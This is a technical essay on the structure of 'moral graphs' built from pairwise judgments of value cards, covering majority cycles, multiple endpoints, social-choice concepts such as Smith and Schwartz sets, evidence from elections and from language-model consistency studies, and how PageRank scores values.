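The Meaning Alignment Institute expected most cycles to come instead from groups struggling for power. In August 2023 it warned that these groups would vote for whatever protected their interests and ignore the question of what is wise. It argued that this would show up as cycles because "Group A's answers will point one way; group B's, the other."

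Two groups cannot produce a cycle if the members of each group share one consistent ranking, everyone judges every pair, and a majority decides each edge. Suppose group A has 60 people and group B has 40. The vote is 100 to 0 where the groups agree, and group A wins by 60 to 40 where they disagree. Every edge follows group A's ranking, so the graph has no cycle. If the groups are the same size, they tie on every pair they disagree about, and the only edges left are those that both rankings support, which cannot form a cycle either. When everyone judges every pair, a majority cycle therefore needs at least three different rankings.

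The Meaning Alignment Institute's claim does hold for the graph as it was first defined. In the August 2023 design, each edge was one person's vote, so if a member of group A and a member of group B voted in opposite directions on the same pair of values, their votes formed a cycle of two. Such a cycle is a contested pair, and it disappears once a majority decides the direction or a filter removes the pair, as the institute's filter did in the trial.

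This matters because the institute wanted to use cycles to detect attempts by a large group to impose its interests on a smaller one. When the large group votes together, the majority graph has no cycle and its arrows lead to that group's preferred value. The clear "wisdom gradient" the institute described would then only show which side had more votes. The rule that discards an edge when a substantial minority disagrees protects smaller groups better. It would probably discard an edge with a 60 to 40 split, but it might keep one with a 90 to 10 split, even though small minorities need the most protection.

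Conflicts among three or more groups, however, can produce cycles. Suppose three equal groups are dividing a budget and each proposes a plan. A's plan gives 60% to A and 40% to B, B's plan gives 60% to B and 40% to C, and C's plan gives 60% to C and 40% to A. Groups B and C do better under B's plan than under A's, C and A do better under C's than under B's, and A and B do better under A's than under C's. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, caused by a conflict over who gets what. If people treated values cards as stand-ins for such interests, the graph could contain the cycles that the institute expected. But these cycles are impossible if one united group has more than half the votes.

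Miller distinguishes reinforcing preferences, where the same people are on the same side of every question, from crosscutting preferences, where the sides change from one question to the next. If two questions each split people almost evenly and the answers are unrelated, only slightly more than a quarter of people may be on the winning side of both. Reinforcing preferences can create a permanent majority and a permanent minority, and they don't produce a cycle. A Condorcet cycle can occur only if no single group wins every vote, so it is closer to a sign that power is spread out than that one side is dominating the other.

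Two groups can produce a cycle if the software shows them different pairs. Suppose group A thinks Z is wisest, then Y, then X, and group B thinks the reverse. If only members of A compare X with Y and Y with Z, and only members of B compare X with Z, the votes produce X→Y→Z→X, where each arrow points to the value judged wiser. The groups do disagree, but the cycle appears only because they judged different pairs.

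A reader who suspects a struggle between two groups can check whether the same people are outvoted on each contested pair. This requires a record of each person's votes, including those on edges that the filters removed, and enough votes per person to show a pattern. Three per person would rarely be enough.

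## How often cycles turn up in real judgments

In principle, majority votes can produce any pattern of cycles, even when each person's judgments are consistent. How surprising a cycle in a particular graph should be depends on how often cycles occur in practice. The largest body of evidence comes from elections and polls in which voters rank the options.

### Elections and internet polls

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. When people have compared every pair and there are no ties, a majority graph has exactly one endpoint, because any two groups of options are joined by an edge, and the group that edge leaves can't be an endpoint. The endpoint is a single option if there is a Condorcet winner and a cycle if there isn't. The share of elections without a Condorcet winner therefore gives a rough idea of how often the top options form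 a cycle.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, gathered such data to test a voting method derived from PageRank.

| Source | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 (26%) |

Of the 1,936 elections, 16 (0.8%) had no winner. If every possible ranking were equally common, a large electorate would have no winner about a quarter of the time with five candidates and more than a third of the time with seven. The American elections averaged five candidates and the Scottish ones seven, so real voters' rankings must have a lot in common.

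The polls come from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote on any subject. Those with a winner averaged nine options but only 33 ballots, and ties are common in such small groups. If each of 32 people is equally likely to prefer either of two options, they tie about 14% of the time. A tie at the top leaves a poll without a Condorcet winner even if it has no cycle, so cycles at the top must account for less than the full 26%. But these figures miss any cycle among the losing options.

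The polls are probably the better guide to a moral graph, since the edges in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial averaged at most 15 votes each. But poll voters could rank all the options, while the trial covered only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so neither percentage applies directly to a moral graph.

The two American elections without a Condorcet winner also show how fragile real cycles can be. In a 2021 race for a Minneapolis council seat, with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had switched from Worlobah to Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes. A filter like the Meaning Alignment Institute's, which discards an edge when a substantial minority disagrees, would remove all three edges of the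 Minneapolis cycle and leave three separate endpoints.

### Whether deliberation reduces cycles

One explanation for the rarity of cycles is that voters often see the options as lying along a line, for instance from left to right. Rankings are single-peaked if all voters have a favourite point on the same line and like options less the further they are from it in either direction. Voters can disagree completely about the best option and still have single-peaked rankings. If rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option, so no cycle can form.

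Ana, Ben and Cleo's rankings don't fit any such line, because nobody would rank the middle of three options last, and each of their three values is ranked last by one of them. If talking led Cleo to see independence as a midpoint between comfort and candour, she could no longer rank it last, and the cycle would disappear even if she still thought comfort the wisest.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation has this effect using nine Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues before and after deliberating. The issues included electricity policy in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven. The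 researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line.

That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by an average of 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and 12 points on the three of moderate prominence, but fell by about half a point on the three most prominent. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was on how towns around New Haven should divide tax revenue. The prominent issues had fewer options, which makes a high starting share easier to reach, but the pattern remained after a rough correction for this.

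Participants' first choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, and on average participants became slightly more divided. The share rose by 15 points among participants who answered more factual questions correctly at the end and by 5 points among the others, which suggests that learning mattered. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing. Most of the change on tax sharing came while each group was discussing it, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the change.

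But the study measures a condition that makes cycles less likely, and there were no cycles at the top for deliberation to remove. List and colleagues report a Condorcet winner on all 13 issues both before and after the discussions, although the winner changed on eight. Their results therefore support the proposed mechanism but do not show that deliberation reduced the number of cycles.

Simulations suggest that the effect depends on how people deliberate. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that when simulated participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tends to create incoherent group preferences. In an earlier simulation, *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), agents conformed to the majority among others with similar rankings before everyone voted. If agents listened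 only to those with rankings very close to their own, a consistent group ranking was no more likely than if they hadn't interacted. If they listened to a wider range of agents, a consistent ranking was much more likely, but herding also left fewer distinct rankings in the population.

Participants in the moral graph trial read stories instead of talking to one another, and the software chose stories close to their own values. If people behave like the simulated agents, such narrow contact should do little to prevent cycles. But GPT-4 wrote every story, so the stories could still have prevented cycles by giving participants a common ordering. List and colleagues note a similar possibility in politics, where people may adopt ready-made rankings from leaders they identify with, which makes the public's rankings fit a line without much thought.

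### Consistency within one person

Cycles can also come from one person's judgments. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* (2021), 94 students compared motives in pairs and could call two motives equally important. About 60% of them never violated transitivity, and on average, students violated it in 4% of the sets of three motives. Of the 27 possible ways to answer the three comparisons in a set, 14 violate transitivity, so random answers would have given a rate of 52%. Some students were much less consistent, with violations in up to 55% of their sets.

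Moral judgments are harder to test because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. Researchers therefore compare people's choices with models that allow for some variation:

- Under the **single-order model**, a person has one ranking and sides with it at least half the time on every pair.
- The **strict single-order model** raises this to a high level of consistency, such as 90%.
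- Under the **mixture model**, a person has several complete rankings and draws on one or another from choice to choice.

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) applied models of these kinds to the moral choices of 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with both the single-order model and the mixture model, while the strict model performed poorly. A statistical comparison favoured the mixture model. The sample is too small to show that moral cycles within individuals are rare in general, but the results do not support the idea that they are common.

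If people do draw on several rankings, a single vote is less informative about them than it seems. Someone who is equally likely to use Ana's, Ben's or Cleo's ranking each time would support each edge of the cycle two times out of three. Condorcet's paradox can therefore arise within one person, even though each ranking they use is consistent. Detecting this requires asking the same person about the same pairs repeatedly, but the trial's participants judged only three stories each.

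### Five language models

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They used seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. In each question, they described two violations, such as a student cheating in an exam and a boy throwing rocks at cows, and asked which was morally worse.

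Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers took descriptions of violations from an existing collection, grouped them into six levels of severity and presented every pair at each level in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. They read each answer's probability from the model's output, so they did not need to ask the same question many times.

| Model of choice | Sets that fitted, out of 60 |
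|---|---|
| Single order | 36 |
| Strict single order (90%) | 8 |
| Mixture of orders | 13 |

These results are far from random, since deciding each of the 21 pairs by coin toss would produce a consistent ranking in only 0.24% of sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent. Its judgments fit a single order in 10 of its 12 sets and a strict order in six. But in 26 of 30 cases, swapping which violation came first changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

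Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. The averages for four of the five models, all but Llama 4, now fitted both a single order and a mixture of orders. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Gemini's averages fitted the mixture model even though none of its 12 individual sets had.

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. The paper's text names GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking in two sets. Either way, someone who saw only the averages would credit three models with an order of priorities that appeared in none of their complete sets of choices.

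The researchers had to switch off step-by-step reasoning, so the study's results may not hold for models that reason before they answer. They also took the principles and severity ratings from human raters and did not check whether the models would classify the violations the same way.

### How averaging can produce an order

In Condorcet's paradox, consistent rankings combine into a cycle. Wasson and colleagues found the reverse, where inconsistent sets of choices combined into an order. In a small invented example of how this can happen, two judges compare values X, Y and Z several times. The table shows the share of the time that each judge takes each view.

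| Judgment | First judge | Second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is wiser than X | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Z is wiser than Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| X is wiser than Z | 60% | 10% | 35% |

The first judge's choices usually form the cycle X→Y→Z→X, and the second judge's usually form the reverse cycle. Averaging their choices gives a clear order that neither judge holds, with Z wisest and X least wise. Their opposite errors cancel out, leaving the small difference between the two judges.

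Neither judge fits the mixture model. For a mixture of consistent rankings, the shares supporting the three edges of a cycle can add up to at most 2, the same limit as for a group of consistent voters. The first judge's shares add up to 2.4, and the second judge's shares for the opposite cycle add up to 2.1. The two judges' averaged shares are within the limit in both directions.

If the mixture model fits every set, it also fits their average, because combining mixtures of rankings gives another mixture of rankings. But the model can easily fit the average even when it fits none of the sets. In an extreme case, a judge might always choose whichever option came first. Averaging over both presentation orders would then give 50% for every pair, which an equal mixture of all rankings fits perfectly, even though the judge ignored the content.

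With the single-order model, averaging can create or destroy an order, so it is debatable whether the models' averaged rankings are mere artefacts. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging is a standard way to cancel a preference for the first option, and what remains may be a real, if weak, tendency. Averaging over six sets of different violations is harder to defend, because a reasonable judge might rank the principles differently in different cases. The severity of the examples could also explain part of the shared ranking, because human raters considered the physical harm worse than the disloyalty at every level.

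A moral graph pools judgments too, across people and sometimes across situations that share a context label. The pooled graph can therefore lack cycles even if each participant's own judgments contain them, or contain a cycle even if every participant is consistent.

### A chance baseline for the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their trial. To judge whether that is few, we can compare it with the number we would expect if a coin toss had decided the direction of every edge.

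The calculation assumes that each of the graph's 100 edges links a different pair of its 85 values. If some pairs appear twice under different contexts, the count below includes two-edge loops that exist only because it pools contexts.

Ignore the directions of the edges for a moment, and suppose that the graph consists of c disconnected pieces. Joining 85 values into c pieces takes 85 − c edges. Every further edge closes a loop, so the number of independent loops is

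100 − (85 − c) = 15 + c

This gives 16 loops if the graph is in one piece and 25 if it is in ten pieces. Counting loops separately within each context can only reduce the total, because a loop may combine edges from several contexts.

A loop is a cycle only if all its edges point the same way round. A loop with k edges has 2ᵏ possible combinations of directions, and two of them are cycles, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The probability that a loop is a cycle is therefore 2/2ᵏ, or 2^(1−k). The next table applies this to a connected graph whose 16 loops share no edges.

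| Edges in each loop | Chance that a loop is a cycle | Expected cycles | Chance of no cycle | Chance of one at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 1% | 6% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2 | 12% | 39% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1 | 36% | 74% |
| 6 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 60% | 91% |

If the loops have five or six edges, random directions would usually produce no more cycles than the trial found. If they are all triangles, finding only one cycle would be some evidence that the directions are not random. The evidence is also stronger if there are more pieces. With ten pieces and loops of four edges, the chance that random directions produce at most one cycle falls from 39% to 16%.

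Loops that share edges can change the chance of finding no cycles much more. Comparing every pair among seven values takes 21 edges and creates 15 independent loops, almost as many as in an entire one-piece graph. If the edges' directions were random, those seven values would have no cycles only 0.24% of the time, the same baseline as for the seven principles in Wasson and colleagues' study. With nearly the same number of loops, the absence of cycles can therefore be unremarkable or very striking, depending on where the edges are.

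Anyone with the list of edges can estimate the chance baseline for the actual graph by keeping the pairs as they are, choosing each direction at random, and counting the cycles within each context. After a few thousand repetitions, the baseline is the share of runs with one cycle or none.

A low baseline would rule out random choices, but it would not show that participants agreed on the order of the values. GPT-4's stories could also have kept the number of cycles low if they ran consistently in one direction.

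The one cycle also doesn't show that people's judgments were circular, because random sampling can produce a cycle. Suppose that in the whole population 60% of people think Y wiser than X, 60% think Z wiser than Y, and 60% think Z wiser than X. The majorities then rank Z first, Y second and X third. If 15 people chosen at random vote on each pair, and each must pick one value, a given edge points the wrong way 21% of the time. The three edges then form a cycle about 17% of the time, compared with 25% if every edge were decided by a coin toss.

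## Why a graph can have several endpoints

A graph can have several endpoints only if some pairs of values have no edge between them. If every pair had an edge, the graph would have exactly one endpoint, however much people disagreed. How to interpret several endpoints therefore depends on why those edges are missing.

### Why no edge can join two endpoints

Suppose a graph has two endpoints, S and T. No edge leaves an endpoint. For any value s in S and any value t in T, an edge from s to t would leave S, and an edge from t to s would leave T, so there is no edge between them. If S contains m values and T contains n, all m × n pairs between them must lack an edge.

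*A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (Goto, Nakada and Fujishige, 2026) includes this result in an appendix. It also proves that when every pair has an edge, the components form a single ranking, so only the top one is an endpoint. Its arrows run from winner to loser, so its "maximal" components are the terminal components here.

In the seven-value example from the start, the endpoints are {A,B,C} and {G}, so there can be no edge between G and any of A, B or C. Adding one such edge, in either direction, would leave a single endpoint. For example, an edge from A to G would leave only {G}, and an edge from G to A would leave only {A,B,C}.

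A graph can have several endpoints only if some pairs of values have no edge between them, but a missing edge does not guarantee several endpoints. D and F have no edge between them, yet neither is an endpoint, because each has an edge leading to another value.

A graph with few edges is very likely to have several endpoints. Klingefjord and colleagues' graph has 85 values and 100 edges. For one value to be the only endpoint, each of the other 84 needs at least one outgoing edge, which leaves only 16 edges to spare. If 25 of the edges started from values that already had another outgoing edge, only 75 values would have an outgoing edge, and the other ten would be endpoints.

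The chance that two endpoints have no edges between them also depends on their sizes. If 100 edges were placed at random among 85 values, they would cover 2.8% of pairs, and two given values would have no edge between them 97% of the time. Two groups of three values, with nine pairs between them, would have none 77% of the time. If edges covered half of all pairs, these figures would fall to 50% and 0.2%. A lack of edges between two large endpoints therefore needs an explanation in a well-covered graph, but in the trial's graph we would expect it from the coverage alone.

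### The same sets in social choice theory

Voting theorists faced this problem when they asked which candidates count as best if none beats all the others. One answer is the Smith set, or top cycle, which *Split Cycle* (2020) defines as the smallest set in which every member beats every candidate outside it. Subochev (2008), in *Dominant, weakly stable, uncovered sets*, shows that there is always exactly one such set. When every pair has an edge, the Smith set is the graph's only endpoint.

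In the 1970s, the political theorist Thomas Schwartz proposed a weaker requirement: nobody outside the set may beat a member. Several separate sets can meet this requirement when some pairs are tied, so Schwartz combined the smallest ones. Goto and colleagues note that this combined set, called the Schwartz set, is the union of all the endpoints. Kalai and Schmeidler studied the same set in game theory in *An Admissible Set Occurring in Various Bargaining Situations* (1977), and Andrikopoulos and Sampanis note in *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (2026) that the two definitions are equivalent.

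Combining the endpoints hides how many there are. Inarra, Kuipers and Olaizola (2001), in *Absorbing sets in coalitional systems*, keep them apart and call each one an absorbing set. Applied to the seven-value example, the definitions give very different results:

| Set | Contents | Seven-value example |
|---|---|---|
| Smith set | Smallest set whose members are all judged wiser than every value outside | All seven values |
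| Schwartz set or admissible set | All endpoints combined | A, B, C, G |
| Absorbing sets | Each endpoint separately | {A,B,C} and {G} |

One missing edge can enlarge the Smith set from three candidates to seven, as it did in a real vote. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes how the Berlin Pirate Party chose its leading candidate in 2011, with seven candidates and 106 valid ballots. Magalski, Baum and Mayer formed a cycle. They beat the other four candidates in 11 of 12 pairings, and in the twelfth Magalski tied with Wittich. The Schwartz set contained only the three, but the Smith set had to include Wittich, whom Magalski had not beaten, then Höfinghoff, who had beaten Wittich, and so on until it contained all seven.

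The Smith set is therefore almost useless for a graph with many gaps. It excludes a value only if that value has an edge to every member of the set. With 100 edges among 85 values, the Smith set contains all 85 unless one value has edges to all the others or from all the others. Absorbing sets suit a moral graph better. Inarra and colleagues also show that picking one member from each absorbing set gives a collection that every other value has a path to. The number of endpoints is the smallest possible size of such a collection. In the seven-value example, the smallest collection has two values, such as A and G.

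*A characterization of absorbing sets in coalition formation games* (2020) adds that in the games it studies, an absorbing set has either one member or at least three. The same is true of a moral graph in which a majority decides each edge within one context, because a cycle of two values would need a majority to judge each wiser than the other. If an endpoint has exactly two values, the data probably record opposing votes as separate edges or mix several contexts.

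### Four reasons for a missing edge

In an election where everyone ranks every candidate, a missing edge means a tie. In Inarra and colleagues' games, it means that the players would not make that move, given their payoffs. In both cases, the missing edge is itself a result. In a moral graph, an edge can be missing for four reasons, apart from any edges that the makers remove to break a cycle.

Two values may both be endpoints because the graph's makers never asked anyone to compare them. The software in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial grouped values before pairing them, and it generated stories continuously as participants added cards. A card added early could appear in stories for hundreds of later participants, while the last participant's card might not appear in any. A late card can therefore become an endpoint only because nobody had the chance to judge another value wiser.

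The pair may also have received too few votes. If an edge needed ten votes, the 1,500 answers possible in the trial could support at most 150 edges, fewer than the 153 pairs among 18 values. A pair can have too few votes for an edge even if everyone who saw it agreed.

People may have judged two values to be parallel concerns, or been unsure which was wiser. In the parenting example, moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment counted as a shift in focus, so neither value ranked above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues add that there is no obvious balancing value by which to tell when each applies and why. If neither value has an edge leading to another value, both are endpoints, even though people agree about how they relate.

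The paper does not give the votes behind this example. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October report has a separate answer for parallel concerns, which would make such votes easier to interpret. If 20 people all choose that answer, they have reached a clear verdict, but the finished graph has no edge between the two values, just as it would if all 20 were unsure.

Finally, people may have split over which of two values is wiser, so the filter dropped the edge between them. The other three causes don't involve such disagreement. The October report counts two pairs with this kind of split among the 71 with enough votes, so most of the gaps in the trial's graph must have other causes.

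Two endpoints can also be separate for several reasons at once. For example, an endpoint of three values and another of four have 12 pairs of values between them. People might have disagreed about two of those pairs, called three parallel and never seen the other seven. An agreed direction on any one of those seven would have removed an endpoint. Finding out whether the separation would last requires the voting records and new questions.

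### Parity and incomparable goods

Even if the makers had asked about every pair of values, some pairs might still have no edge because neither value is wiser. Value pluralists, who hold that there are many basic goods and no single measure for them, would expect this. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that some great goods conflict, so choosing one means losing part of another. Joseph Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that some goods cannot be compared in value at all. For example, he argued that someone willing to put a price on a friendship has not understood what friendship is.

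In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other. They were not equal either, because a slightly more creative Michelangelo would still not clearly surpass Mozart. But Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine improving that sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step could make two comparable artists incomparable. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

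The same test works on values cards. Suppose someone adds an item to the curiosity card that makes it slightly wiser. If curiosity and a healthy family environment had been equally wise, the improved card should now be wiser. People would probably still call a move between them a shift in focus, which suggests that the two values were not equally wise. They might be on a par or incomparable, but the graph looks the same either way. The improved card replaces the old one at the end of its chain, and the graph still has two endpoints.

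Even when endpoints are on a par or incomparable, people may still find a more comprehensive value, in Chang's sense, that joins them. In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues say such a value might show how to do both things at once, or point to something further that gets closer to the root of the matter. For example, a parent might come to value exploring a child's interests together as a family.

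A pluralist can reply that such a card may only list the two old values under a new title. If it gives no guidance on what to do when a curious child wants to spend every evening away from the family, it leaves the conflict unresolved. Chang's own example of the corkscrew, the equation and the sushi suggests that some goods have no larger value that unites them. Whether a balancing value exists has to be settled case by case. Failing to find one among 85 cards is weak evidence that there is none, but the possibility of a better card is not evidence of convergence.

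### Two blocs and two clean endpoints

People can disagree about a few pairs of values and still produce a graph that shows no sign of conflict. Suppose 100 people judge how an AI should advise someone who has quarrelled with their parents, and they compare every pair of six values: winning the argument, avoiding trouble, obedience, devotion, self-expression and self-knowledge.

Everyone agrees that avoiding trouble is wiser than winning the argument, and that the other four values are wiser than both. They also agree that devotion is wiser than obedience and self-knowledge is wiser than self-expression. But a bloc of 60 thinks that self-expression and self-knowledge are both wiser than obedience and devotion, while a bloc of 40 thinks the opposite. The blocs agree on 11 of the 15 pairs and split 60 to 40 on the other four.

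| Treatment of the four contested pairs | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Self-knowledge |
| Draw an edge in each direction | One group of four: obedience, devotion, self-expression, self-knowledge |
| Leave the edges out | Devotion; self-knowledge |

Following the majority produces no cycle and leaves the larger bloc's favourite as the only endpoint, as the earlier argument about two blocs implies. Discarding edges with a substantial opposing minority produces the bottom row. The resulting graph has 11 unanimous edges and two chains, but it no longer shows 400 of the 1,500 votes.

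The two endpoints represent these people more fairly than a single endpoint that 40 of them reject. But it would be wrong to say the graph shows only agreement, because the blocs disagree about which final value is wiser.

### How new edges and values change the count

A new edge can remove at most one endpoint, because only the value it starts from can stop being an endpoint. Reducing k endpoints to one therefore takes at least k − 1 new edges, and that many are enough if each runs from one endpoint to another. For example, a graph with ten endpoints may need only nine more judgments to have a single endpoint.

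A new value can remove an endpoint, add one or leave the number unchanged:

| Edges of the new value Z | Change in the number of endpoints |
|---|---|
| None | One more |
| Only from values that are not in an endpoint | One more |
| From one endpoint, with none leading out | None: Z replaces that endpoint |
| From two endpoints, with none leading out | One fewer |
| From one endpoint and to another | One fewer |

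In one case from the trial, two chains of values split and then joined. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that participants thought helping people find mentors or explore different options was better than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They thought helping people examine the viewpoints critically was better still, so both chains lead to that value. Without it, mentors and exploration could have been two endpoints.

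The institute also searched its data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but each judged the same third value wiser than their own. It reports finding many. This is encouraging because a third value can unite people who would never adopt each other's. But the search matches individuals, so it does not show that most Republicans or most Democrats would make the same judgment. The Republican in a matched pair also may not think the third value is wiser than the Democrat's.

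If people judge Z wiser than A, the whole cycle {A,B,C} now leads to Z, even if nobody has compared Z with B or C. This makes it easy to join large endpoints with very little evidence.

Adding participants can raise or lower the number of endpoints. The trial produced about one distinct value for every six participants, and six people could give at most 18 answers. That is enough for one edge if an edge needs 15 votes, so the graph would gain values about as fast as edges. In a larger trial, more people would probably express values already in the graph, leaving more votes to connect them. But if the organisers also added new topics or recruited from other cultures, the number of values could grow faster than the number of votes, which would increase the number of endpoints. This makes it hard to compare graphs of different sizes by counting their endpoints.

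### Endpoints in separate contexts

Each context has its own graph and therefore at least one endpoint, so having different endpoints in different contexts does not indicate disagreement. For example, people can consistently want an AI to comfort someone in distress and to be frank with someone making a decision. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly argue that, in training, branches of the graph that apply to the same prompt support each other rather than compete, because the context changes during a conversation.

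In one branch, on religion, the winning card is "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this card, ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. There is no reason to expect the same card to win when a parent asks about homework.

Combining contexts can make the number of endpoints too high. Suppose Y is judged wiser than X in one context and S wiser than R in another. Each context has one endpoint, but the combined graph has two, which looks like divergence even though nobody disagreed. Combining votes before drawing the edges can also remove an edge. If 20 people judge Y wiser than X in one context and 20 judge X wiser than Y in another, the combined vote is tied. The graph then has no edge between X and Y, and both become endpoints, although each context had a unanimous answer.

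Combining judgments from different situations can also make the number of endpoints too low. Suppose people regard curiosity and a healthy family environment as parallel concerns when a child won't do his homework, but consider the family environment wiser when the child is grieving. If the graph combines the two situations, the edge from the grief case removes curiosity as an endpoint in both. A model advising on homework would then favor the family environment because of a judgment people made only about grief.

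Keeping contexts separate doesn't help if two labels describe the same situation, as "when the user is in distress" and "when advising someone in distress" could easily do. If people judge Z wiser than X under the first label and wiser than Y under the second, Y has no outgoing edge in the first graph and X has none in the second. If both graphs include all three values, the first has endpoints Y and Z, and the second has X and Z. Merging the labels would leave Z as the only endpoint.

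The number of endpoints also depends on which value cards belong to a context. Including all 85 in every context would turn each irrelevant card into an endpoint. Including only cards with an edge in that context avoids this but drops relevant cards that nobody has compared. A safer rule is to include every card that participants wrote for that situation or judged to apply to it, and to list the cards without edges separately.

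## What PageRank does with cycles and several endpoints

Klingefjord and colleagues scored the values with PageRank and chose the highest scorer in each context, rather than looking for endpoints. A ranked list always has a top value, even if the graph has three endpoints or ends in a cycle, so readers cannot tell the graph's shape from the list alone.

### How the score works

The score describes an imaginary walker moving through the graph. At each step, the walker follows an outgoing edge with probability d, the damping factor, choosing at random if there are several. With probability 1 − d, the walker instead jumps to a random value anywhere in the graph. A value's score is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run. In a graph of N values, the score of value v is

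PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

The sum covers every value u with an edge to v, and L(u) is the number of edges that leave u. Each value therefore passes most of its score, in equal parts, to the values that people judged wiser than it. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who devised the method for web pages, recommended setting d to 0.85. Todd and Volić note that popular software packages still use 0.85 by default.

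### Passing votes up a chain

Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it lets votes build on each other. In the earlier example of Alice, Betty and Carla, Alice's vote for Betty's value also counts towards Carla's. The researchers compare this to filling a unique role by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the referrals, instead of asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

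A vote loses weight at each edge it crosses. With d at 0.85, in a chain of three values, 85% of Alice's starting weight reaches Betty's value and 72% reaches Carla's. On a long chain, the walker follows an average of 5.7 edges before jumping. With d at 0.5, the average is one edge.

In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute had proposed a more explicit control, a setting called h that would fix how far up the "wisdom gradient" a vote could travel. The most cautious choice would count only direct votes. The institute hoped to find an h that made a model wiser than most users would expect, while its behaviour still seemed grounded in what they had contributed. PageRank has no such cut-off, so d has to control how far votes travel. Klingefjord and colleagues think transitivity holds for at least one step in their data, but votes travel much further than that when d is 0.85.

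The institute prefers to pass votes on only where there are no cycles, which makes sense because the winner in a cycle depends on h, the number of steps. In A→B→C→A, a vote that starts at A supports B after one step, C after two and A again after three. But the researchers ignored the edges of the trial's one cycle, so their graph would have had no cycles whether or not participants agreed about the order.

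In the standard formula, these votes also belong to cards rather than people, so a card held by 40 participants starts with the same weight as one held by a single participant. The graph's makers could instead start each card with a weight equal to its number of holders.

### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

Klingefjord and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that PageRank brings expert values to the top. They treated relevant life experience as a proxy for expertise, and used a language model to find participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 conversations, which had produced 20 different values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of these conversations, or about 13. The researchers then recalculated the ranking as they added more participants' edges. Informed Autonomy rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked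 values by direct votes.

This shows that the two methods can favour different values with the same participants, and that a value can win under PageRank without being the most popular. It is weaker evidence that PageRank finds expertise, because some value has to reach the top as edges accumulate and the researchers tracked only one. 78% of the conversations with experienced participants had led to other values. Tracking all 20 values from these participants would show whether they tend to rise more than values from people without that experience.

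The choice of stories may also have helped Informed Autonomy rank highly. Participants mostly judged stories about values close to their own, so people who held Informed Autonomy probably cast many of the votes on it. A high rank also doesn't show that a value is wiser than the ones below it, because the test had no other measure of wisdom.

### The seven-value example

In the seven-value example, the edges are A→B, B→C, C→A, D→A, E→A and F→G, and the endpoints are the cycle {A,B,C} and the value G. G is a dangling node (no edge leaves it), so the formula needs an extra rule for a walker who arrives there. Avrachenkov, Litvak and Pham list three natural rules in *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor*. The walker can jump to a random value, stay put, or step back to the previous value. The original version of PageRank uses the random jump. Staying put has the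 same effect as adding a self-loop, an edge from G to itself.

With d at 0.85, the three rules give these scores:

| Value | Random jump | Self-loop | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.306 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| B | 0.288 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.272 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| D and E, each | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| F | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.143 |
| G | 0.051 | 0.264 | 0.143 |

With the same votes, A wins under the first rule and G wins under the second. Stepping back gives F the same score as G, even though people judged G wiser than F.

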